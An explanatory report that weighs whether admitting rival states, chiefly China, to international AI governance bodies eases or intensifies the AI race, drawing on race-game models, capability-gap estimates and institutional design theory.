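# Admitting rival states to international AI governance bodies and the effect on competition

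## The bodies, their members and the decision to be made

Many separate bodies govern AI internationally, with no single authority over them. They include summits, technical committees, networks of government testing offices, and groups of states that coordinate what their companies may sell abroad. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare fifteen such bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They call them together a regime complex, political scientists' term for a set of overlapping institutions in which none outranks the rest.

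The decision is whether to admit a rival state that is developing frontier AI, or its experts or companies, to an existing international AI governance body. A rival state is one that the body's members treat as a strategic competitor. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. Inclusion can be full membership, observer status or signing a declaration.

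In practice the rival is mostly China, and the United States and its allies lead most of the bodies. The United States can also be the rival invited to join. In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited it to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had founded in Shanghai that July, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, relaying the South China Morning Post.

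### What the bodies can and cannot decide

A summit brings leaders or ministers together and usually ends in a declaration. Governments that sign it make a political commitment. Companies can choose to follow the declaration, but they do not have to change anything unless a government turns it into law. The host's main power is therefore deciding whom to invite.

A standards body writes technical documents that set out definitions, test procedures and requirements for managing risk. The relevant body for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Such a committee can settle what a term or measurement means for a whole industry. It cannot order anyone to comply, but a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid once laws or contracts refer to it.

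The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links AI safety institutes, the government-backed offices that test advanced models and study their risks. The Network had "AI Safety Institutes" in its name until December 2025, and some of the institutes now have other names too. Participants include Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the Network's first guidance document, which covers how to choose benchmarks, keep two evaluations comparable and draw out a model's full ability.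 This guidance can make one institute's results usable by another, but it doesn't give the Network power to license a model or stop a release.

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. An export-control regime, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a group of states that coordinate their controls, though each state issues its own licences. The US Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which controlled exports need a licence. Because the controls cover technical knowledge as well as chips, they may also limit what an American engineer can show a Chinese colleague at a committee meeting.

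The United Nations' scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, and WAICO, are harder to classify because they are forums with broad agendas. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), WAICO's founding agreement provides for a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The first of WAICO's three priorities is building AI capacity in developing countries.

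Few of these bodies have much formal structure. Guey and colleagues scored each out of five by counting how many of these features it had: a defined membership, rules for voting, a secretariat, its own budget and a published charter. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law, scored five. The Network, the G7 Hiroshima process (the Group of Seven's joint work on AI) and the UN panel and dialogue scored three, and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul scored two. A rival that joins a low-scoring body gains a say in its agenda and guidance, but rarely a vote on what anyone may build. If the body decides by consensus, however, the new member can veto its decisions.

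### Who has a seat

The Network had ten members in July 2026, according to UK AISI: the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), created in February 2025, is not among them.

WAICO had 29 signatories on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and SESEC listed 37 members soon afterwards. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the figure at 38 by November and reported that China was the first of them to approve the agreement at home. Signing and ratifying are separate steps, so the count of 38 overstates how many states had finished joining.

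The second column of the table follows Guey and colleagues' coding of each body's entry rule. "Values-gated" means that members admit states that already share certain political commitments, such as human rights and democracy. The entry rule doesn't indicate attendance, since an eligible state can stay away. A dash means only that the works cited for this table don't document whether the state has a seat.

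| Body | Rule of entry | US government | Chinese government | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Values-gated | Member, through CAISI | Not a member | No membership; the members are institutes |
| AI summit series | Club (coded for Bletchley and Seoul) | – | – | – |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Open to all states | Eligible | Eligible; publicly backs the UN as the forum for AI | – |
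| G7 Hiroshima process | Values-gated | Member of the G7 | Outside the G7 | – |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | – | – | – | – |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | – | – | – | – |
| WAICO | Open to all states | Not a member; China invited it in November 2026 | Founding member and host | No membership; states join, and other states and intergovernmental organizations may observe |

In the summer of 2026, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, publicly promised to work with other countries on AI governance through the UN, according to China Daily (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. His promise concerns where to negotiate and leaves open what China would agree to.

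The two camps overlap a little. Kenya belongs to both the Network and WAICO, so one side's values-based membership requirement has not forced every state to choose between them.

China's absence from the Network also hasn't stopped members from testing Chinese models. Many Chinese developers publish their models as open weights, so anyone can download, run and test them without permission, whether or not China is a member. CAISI tested one of these models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the month it was released. Membership could matter more for unreleased models, the methods behind tests, and draft guidance.

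### Three kinds of competitive pressure

Competitive pressure is the incentive to do something first because a rival might. There are at least three different things states could try to do first, but people who argue over whether including rivals would ease competition often treat it as a single quantity.

Rival states compete on the speed of AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for pacing, which means letting AI capability grow only as fast as safety measures advance. He added that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. She takes their implicit answer to be "the larger, the better". If so, no lead would be large enough to relieve the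 pressure to keep going faster. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, concluded from a lead of six to nine months that "every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

Denying technology to a rival is a separate matter. A government afraid of its rival will restrict technology the rival needs and build substitutes, and the rival may restrict something in return. In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips, targeting both smuggling and Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centres in third countries, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

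Then there is the contest over who writes the rules. Guey and colleagues read WAICO as competitive regime creation, in which a dissatisfied state builds a new institution to challenge the rules of the old ones. They support this with an index that adds up the weight a body's founding text gives to sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts the weight it gives to rights and safety:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

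Each term runs from 0 to 1. WAICO scores +2, the UN panel and dialogue 0, the Network −1 and the G7 process −1.5. The order is informative, but the distances between scores are less reliable, because three terms raise a score and only two lower it, and because WAICO was coded from its proposal, before the founding agreement existed. The contest extends to vocabulary. When Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI safety channel in September 2026, the White House announced that they would also use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

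These pressures can diverge within a week. Days after the new chip controls, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. The controls remained in place. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at the same gathering Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

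Giving a rival state a seat can ease competition in some ways and intensify it in others. If the Network admitted CnAISDA, better knowledge of Chinese safety work might calm American fears about speed, but officials who worry about leaks might demand tighter limits on what American testers share. A Chinese delegation on a standards committee might have less reason to build a rival forum, but it might also use its greater access to fight over every clause in the existing one.

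### How far apart the developers are

In late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly six to seven months. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities, found that gap between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December analysis, gives the same range, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. These figures may well rest on shared data, so I would not count them as independent confirmations.

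Testers arrive at such a figure by finding the American model that a Chinese model matches in score and counting the months between the two release dates. UK AISI did this on 70 narrow cyber tasks and matched Zhipu's GLM-5.2 most closely with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the institute's overall finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat wider on longer simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports that CAISI, which used an aggregate of several skills, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April.

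Single tests can give a very different impression. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. Results like that led to the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A joint government test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed the same model well below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on the LiveBench benchmark at only 3%, with DeepSeek's latest model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). A month later, Artificial Analysis' index, which combines many benchmarks, showed 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, after a change of method that put the Chinese models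 somewhat further behind. A percentage gap on one benchmark doesn't convert into months, and the broader measures are a better guide.

Even the broad figure is uncertain, for two reasons. It compares release dates, so it changes whenever a company delays releasing a finished model. It also includes whatever Chinese developers gain by following close behind American ones, for instance through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). ChinaTalk estimates that without such help the gap would be 13 to 14 months. If that is about right, roughly half of the potential American lead depends on what Chinese developers can see and copy.

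### The case for a seat and the case against

Supporters of inclusion can argue that a state only six or seven months behind will soon have models with the same hazards, so tests or rules that leave it out cover only part of the danger. Regular contact may also correct exaggerated fears about what the other side is building. And a state with a seat has less reason to set up a parallel body with overlapping tasks and a different membership.

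Opponents of admitting a rival state can argue that members see drafts, methods and sometimes results, which the rival could use to catch up or to prepare its models for the tests. If the body decides by consensus, the rival could also stall its work. Guey and colleagues describe the Western clubs as accepting a small membership in order to stay cohesive, and a member that shares few of the others' aims puts that cohesion at risk. Membership may also give the rival standing without changing what its developers do.

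The weight of each argument depends on the body. A summit declaration contains no secrets, but a set of cyber tests loses much of its value once the developers being tested have seen it.

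## Working out whether a rival's membership weakens the incentive to race

Membership in one of these bodies mostly changes what the rival and the other members know about how capable each other's models are, how carefully they test them, and perhaps what they plan to do next. It rarely changes what a rival may build, so whether it weakens the incentive to race depends largely on whether better information does. Game theorists have studied that question since at least 2013 and have reached conflicting answers.

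A race model is a simple game in which each player decides how fast or how carefully to develop a dangerous technology, knowing that the other is deciding too. The theorist looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. Such models are good for showing which assumptions an answer depends on, but they can't forecast what the United States and China will do.

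### When knowing a rival's capability raises the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

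A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill counts. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up must drop to s − Δ to catch it. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore doesn't try to catch up as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, and the leader sets its safety at that limit (or at 1, if its lead is larger than e). This means the leader cuts safety further when its rival is closer. With e = 1, it accepts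 a 90% chance of disaster if its lead is 0.1, and a 40% chance if its lead is 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Maximum capability μ | Teams know no capabilities, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
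| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Developers have a fair idea of their own capability, so only the last two columns are relevant to membership. Learning the rival's capability increases the danger in the first two rows but reduces it in the last. The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* includes only the general finding that danger grows with knowledge. People who cite the paper against transparency should also consider the exception later in the paper.

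Enmity also affects the risk more than information does here. With μ at 2 and capabilities public, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42% to 23%, a bigger change than any between the last two columns. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared discoveries as ways to reduce enmity. A body that revealed capabilities while building some trust could therefore still lower the risk, although the model doesn't show that sitting on a committee together builds trust.

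### How luck changes the result

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added it. Their players are two states racing to put a dangerous military technology into use. Each state's performance k is again its capability minus its safety level, but the better performer only has a better chance:

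probability that state 1 wins = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive a performance lead is in the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m = 1 and more than 99% of the time if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the game turns back into one where the best performer always wins.

Revealing capabilities then has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up, while those that discover they are close drastically cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger in most cases, and that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

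The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, illustrates the danger of not knowing how far a rival has got. Some of its physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, but the government, not knowing how far Germany had got, continued. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive in this sense when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and not very decisive when researchers must search widely for something that works. Developers have improved frontier models a good deal by scaling up and refining earlier ones, which suggests that the AI race is highly decisive and that disclosure is therefore a real danger. If the next large gain needs a new method, their model supports openness.

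A small gap between rivals isn't always dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners to catch up, and the shared risk falls once it has caught up. A Chinese developer six months behind could respond either way, depending on how much each government fears the other's victory.

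### A race in which the developers can respond

Players in the models by Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's groups choose their safety level once. Real developers keep choosing for years and watch each other as they do. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), a response to Amodei's call for pacing, includes both behaviors in its model.

Two developers each pick a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A developer's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a hazard rate λ that may rise with the developer's distance above the threshold.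 A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

Until then, a developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Future profits are discounted at rate r.

The simplest case has a constant hazard above the threshold and two developers that start level with it and with each other. If they pace, they advance with the threshold, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year, and they run no risk. If they race, their profits grow at the full α − β, but the hazard works like an extra discount on the future. Per unit of current profit, the two outcomes are worth:

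joint pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

joint racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

The values r = 0.15, α − β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.08 (roughly an 8% chance of disaster a year) are illustrative, not estimates. With them, joint pacing is worth 1/0.10 = 10, and joint racing is worth 1/0.13, or about 7.7. Pacing is worth more when the extra risk from racing, λ, exceeds the extra growth the pair gets from it, (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here.

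This comparison of payoffs does not by itself make pacing an equilibrium. Neither developer can choose the joint outcome alone, and each has to ask what happens if it slows and the other doesn't. For that, Fudenberg and Koh define a pacing strategy. A developer that is behind races to catch up, the leader decides when to stop and wait for it, and once they are level near the threshold they advance with it together. They then compare this strategy with racing at all times and find three regions:

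- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has the two pacing forever from a level start at the threshold.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

(When the hazard rises with distance, λ in these conditions becomes an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. The three regions use equilibria in which behaviour depends only on current capabilities and safety.)

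The upper cutoff contains α where the lower one contains α − β because the upper one applies to slowing alone and the lower one to slowing together. When both developers slow down, each loses some growth of its own but also suffers less from its rival's growth, so the net loss is α − β. A leader that slows alone, against a rival that races regardless, loses the full α. Between the two cutoffs, the risk is high enough to make slowing together worthwhile but too low to make slowing alone worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, gets 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing throughout. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to give the leader a reason to keep racing.

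The values λ = 0.08 and α − β = 0.10 therefore aren't enough to determine which region applies. If α is 0.12, the upper cutoff is 0.06 and racing isn't an equilibrium. If α is 0.20, the upper cutoff is 0.10, and the two developers can get stuck in a race worth 7.7 to each when 10 was available.

Two features of the pacing strategy would make it hard to win support for it in Washington. First, the leader has to let its rival catch up, while the officials Qian spoke to wanted the largest lead possible. Second, a joint pause stops being worthwhile if capability is already too far ahead of safety. With the numbers above, equally advanced developers that are more than about 1.1 years of full-speed progress beyond the threshold would do better to keep racing than to wait more than two years for safety to catch up.

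### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the model so far, each developer sees its rival's capability at once. In practice, companies hold models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L between building a capability and deploying it, and the rival sees nothing until deployment. A developer that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unseen for the length of the lag and build up a lead of L(1 − g). Its rival will race in response when it finds out, but by then the lead is permanent, and the developer that broke the arrangement earns higher profits until a disaster occurs.

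In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is shorter than some limit, L*. The formula that fixes L* gives the following values when r = 0.15, α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.5, as before:

| α | β | Hazard λ | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | Racing only | None |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | Racing and pacing | 8.2 years |
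| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Racing and pacing | 3.1 years |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Racing and pacing | 1.0 year |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.08 | Pacing only | Any lag |

The limit drops quickly as each side's progress does more harm to the other (a higher β) and as the risk approaches the lower cutoff. Racing is also harder to rule out when progress is hidden. With any lag, joint racing is an equilibrium outcome at every level of hazard, though Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker definition of equilibrium for this result.

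The proposed remedy is to shorten the lag directly by revealing internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator based inside the company, such as METR, an American organization that tests frontier models.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, is less encouraging about transparency. In its model, a developer that stops can never restart, and its rival observes the stop itself. If news of a stop reaches the rival too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither developer ever stops and disaster is certain. With instant news, development stops at or before a definite ceiling in every equilibrium, provided the ceiling is finite.

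Even with perfect information, that ceiling can be high enough to leave much of the rivalry in place. In one of their examples, two firms split a prize according to who is ahead. With a hazard that starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially, by about 49% per unit of time, the frontier stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units of progress. If the split didn't depend on who was ahead, the frontier would stop at 1.0.

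The July paper also introduces trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational and not a type that will race whatever happens. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small when trust is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can backfire at first. A firm that expects to hear quickly about a rival's stop is tempted to wait for that news before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still.

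### What people do when they can see a rival cut corners

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved in a race game. The game builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and three colleagues, in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. But a winner could lose everything. The probability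 of this rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. On average, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.) Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found practically no difference, with an effect size of −0.03 on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. People's appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict how they played either.

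The opponent's last move was a stronger predictor. In a model that adds up the predictors, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In the fullest model, they were about 1.8 times as high for a player who had just played Safe and whose position was average. In a further analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and just short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs that played aggressively from the start.

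The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the model omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers acknowledge that they examined race position only after their original predictions had failed. I think falling behind is a plausible cause of unsafe choices, but it still needs a separate test.

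All the players could see their opponent's moves, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure helps. It does suggest that people respond to a rival's behaviour when they can see it, and that caution or recklessness by one player can lead the other to act the same way. The comparison with the models is also limited because the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, and because the players were individuals with a few pounds at stake.

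### Why the models disagree

Much of the conflict comes from treating three kinds of disclosure as one. A state can disclose its capability, meaning how strong its models are; its safety practice, meaning which precautions it takes, how it tests, and what it does when a model fails; or its intent, meaning whether it plans to keep racing.

Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues compare cases that differ in what players know about capability. In a game with a single move, a player that learns a rival's capability can work out how much safety it must give up to win. Learning about a rival's safety practices would have a different effect. If the runner-up in Armstrong's race could bind itself to full precautions and prove it, the leader could also take full precautions and still win. This follows from the scoring rule, though the paper doesn't work out the case.

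When the game continues over time, even capability news lets each developer see, early enough to respond, whether the other has kept to the agreed pace. This is why the same disclosure can start a race in the 2013 model but hold one back in the September 2026 model.

Sharing safety methods could do more than either. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, both cutoffs fall when the safety threshold rises faster (a higher g). With α = 0.20 and λ = 0.08, racing is an equilibrium at g = 0.5 but not at g = 0.7, where the upper cutoff falls to 0.06. The model takes g as given, so it is an inference that rivals could raise it by pooling their safety research. And if the hazard starts at zero and grows steadily with distance, some levels of risk still support a race however fast safety advances. The categories also overlap in practice. For example, a report on how a model behaved in a cyber test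 reveals both how its developer tests and what the model can do.

The models also differ on what restraint achieves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the first to deploy gains a large advantage, and the players deploy early however large the catastrophe might be. In the September model, a high enough hazard rules out constant racing because the danger depends on the leader, so a leader that pauses makes both sides safer until its rival catches up. A state that believes its rival will deploy anyway sees no such benefit in pausing, since it would lose the advantage and still share in the catastrophe.

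*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common assumption that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to race whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, credible news that a rival is not racing would be very valuable.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither very large nor very small. This result gives no support to inviting a rival to join and offering it information without asking for anything in return.

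### From firms to states, and from disclosure to membership

Applying these results to China's membership takes two further steps, and both are inferences.

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms and mention competition between the United States and China only in footnotes, as a possible application. Governments also care about their power relative to each other, which in the model means a β close to α. The lower cutoff then falls towards zero while the upper one stays at (1 − g)α. Almost any risk makes joint pacing better for both, but racing remains an equilibrium over a wide range of risk levels. If this describes the two governments, each one's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do, and a shared body could plausibly help change those expectations.

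However, each country has several frontier developers that compete with one another as well as with foreign developers, and in the 2013 model, extra teams increase the danger whenever capabilities are public. Admitting China to a testing network would do nothing about the race between Anthropic and OpenAI. A Chinese official who promised restraint would also have to get several companies to comply.

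A member may also reveal little about its AI capabilities. China's open-weight releases already make public much of the capability news that worries Armstrong and colleagues, so it would be wrong to count that news as a drawback of membership.

On the lag argument, a seat would help pacing most if it let each side learn about the other's internal progress before release and soon enough to respond. But both sides guard this information more closely than any other. A seat that gave access only to drafts and meetings would not shorten the lag, so any effect on the race would have to come from shared safety methods or a slow reduction in enmity.

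## Choosing the form of membership

What a rival state can learn and block depends on its form of membership. Its government can join with a vote, attend without one, or send engineers to a single drafting group. Its companies can take part even if its government does not. Existing members can also delay the state's admission or refuse it.

| Form | What the rival gets | What the other members keep |
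|---|---|---|
| Full member | A vote (a veto under a consensus rule), all shared documents, the chance to lead working groups | Only what they never share with the body |
| Observer | A place at some meetings, selected documents | The votes and the most sensitive documents |
| Technical working group only | Drafts and discussion on one subject | The agenda, the votes and the rest of the work |
| Companies or researchers without their government | Expert contact, some influence on drafts | The votes and all dealings between governments |
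| Admission later, on conditions | Full membership once it meets the conditions | Control over the first rules and the conditions |
| Exclusion | Whatever the body publishes | Everything else |

### Matching the form to the problem

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, treat membership as a design choice that states make to suit the problem they face. They offer three conjectures about membership, based on informal argument rather than a formal model.

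The more members stand to gain by cheating, the smaller the group should be. Large groups are harder to police, and when one state breaks a treaty, the others may have to suspend cooperation among themselves to punish it. But a state gains little by departing from a technical standard that everyone else uses, so a standards body can admit almost any state.

States should also restrict membership when they are unsure what an applicant wants. A demanding entry condition then works as a signal, because a state that intends to break the rules won't pay a high price to join. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, makes applicants change their domestic trade rules first. For a condition to separate the two kinds of applicant, it has to satisfy this:

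cost to a state that will cooperate < value of membership < cost to a state that won't

Suppose that membership is worth 5 to any applicant, and that applicants must agree to let other members test their models before release. If the burden of this condition is 3 for a cooperative state and 8 for a state with something to hide, only the cooperative state applies. If the burden is 1 for both, both apply, and their applications don't help members tell them apart. But a state that wants to join to copy other members' methods may value membership at 9, so a burden of 8 won't deter it. Entry conditions are therefore least reliable in the bodies with the most valuable secrets.

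The third conjecture favours a wider membership when states disagree about who gains more. One side's gain looks like the other's loss when there are only two rivals, but that comparison matters less among many members, where a state that loses to one member can gain from another.

All three problems are severe between the United States and China, so the conjectures conflict, and no single form of membership suits every subject. A rival can join an agreement on what "red teaming" means at little risk, because nobody has a reason to cheat on it. Members of an agreement to hold back a finished model would be strongly tempted to cheat, so they would want tough entry conditions or a small group.

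The political scientist Christina Davis has drawn attention to geopolitical selection, in which governments favour politically aligned applicants rather than choosing members with the task in mind. The criterion makes a large difference to who can join the Network, whose values-based entry rule works against China. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposed that applicants instead show a minimum of expertise and capacity. China would probably pass that test, so if the Network adopted it and still kept China out, the reason would be something other than expertise. Kenya, one of the Network's first members, had not yet made clear at the time whether it would set up an institute.

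### Starting with the willing

Many international organizations begin with a few states and add others over time. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this can be rational, because a body that starts small tends to end up with deeper cooperation than one that starts large.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, disputes that conclusion but explains the reasoning clearly. Suppose eleven states share a sea and are numbered by how much each wants to pollute it, with state 1 wanting to pollute least. If all eleven vote by simple majority on a common limit, state 6's preferred limit wins because state 6 is in the middle. If only the first five form a club, state 3 is in the middle and the limit is stricter. The club can admit the others later, as they become willing to accept a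 strict limit. Gilligan cites the European Community, whose six founders left out states that were less willing to integrate their economies.

Research on climate and trade agreements gives this strategy some support. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a climate agreement and finds that a small coalition can grow large. It also describes a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow, short-lived ones. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large groups of states sign shallower trade agreements at first because their preferences differ more, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. If AI bodies behave the same way, a small membership is most useful while the founders are writing the first rules.

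The strategy depends on the excluded state eventually wanting to join on the founders' terms. That is more likely if only members get the benefits, as with a military alliance's protection. When an AI testing network publishes its guidance, nonmembers get much of the benefit too. A state with its own frontier developers also needs the remaining benefits less than a small state would.

### A worked example

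As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI body sets a safety standard from 0 (no precautions) to 10. Willing states, whose developers use 60% of the world's frontier computing power, would accept a standard of 6. Rival states, whose developers use the other 40%, would accept only 2. If the body admits the rivals and decides by consensus, the standard will be 2 for everyone. If it excludes them, its members will follow a standard of 6 and the rivals will follow none.

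If harm depends on the average level of care, weighted by computing power, the two choices compare as follows:

consensus body = (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 2) = 2.0

club = (0.6 × 6) + (0.4 × 0) = 3.6

The club does better, even though it leaves 40% of the computing power uncovered. But its developers compete with rivals that spend nothing on precautions, and may persuade their governments to relax the standard. The club keeps its advantage until its standard falls below about 3.3, since 0.6 × 3.3 is roughly 2.0. If the standard stays at 6, the club keeps its advantage as long as its members hold more than a third of the computing power.

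If harm comes from the least careful developer, the shares no longer matter. The consensus body then scores 2 and the club scores 0, so including rival states is the better choice.

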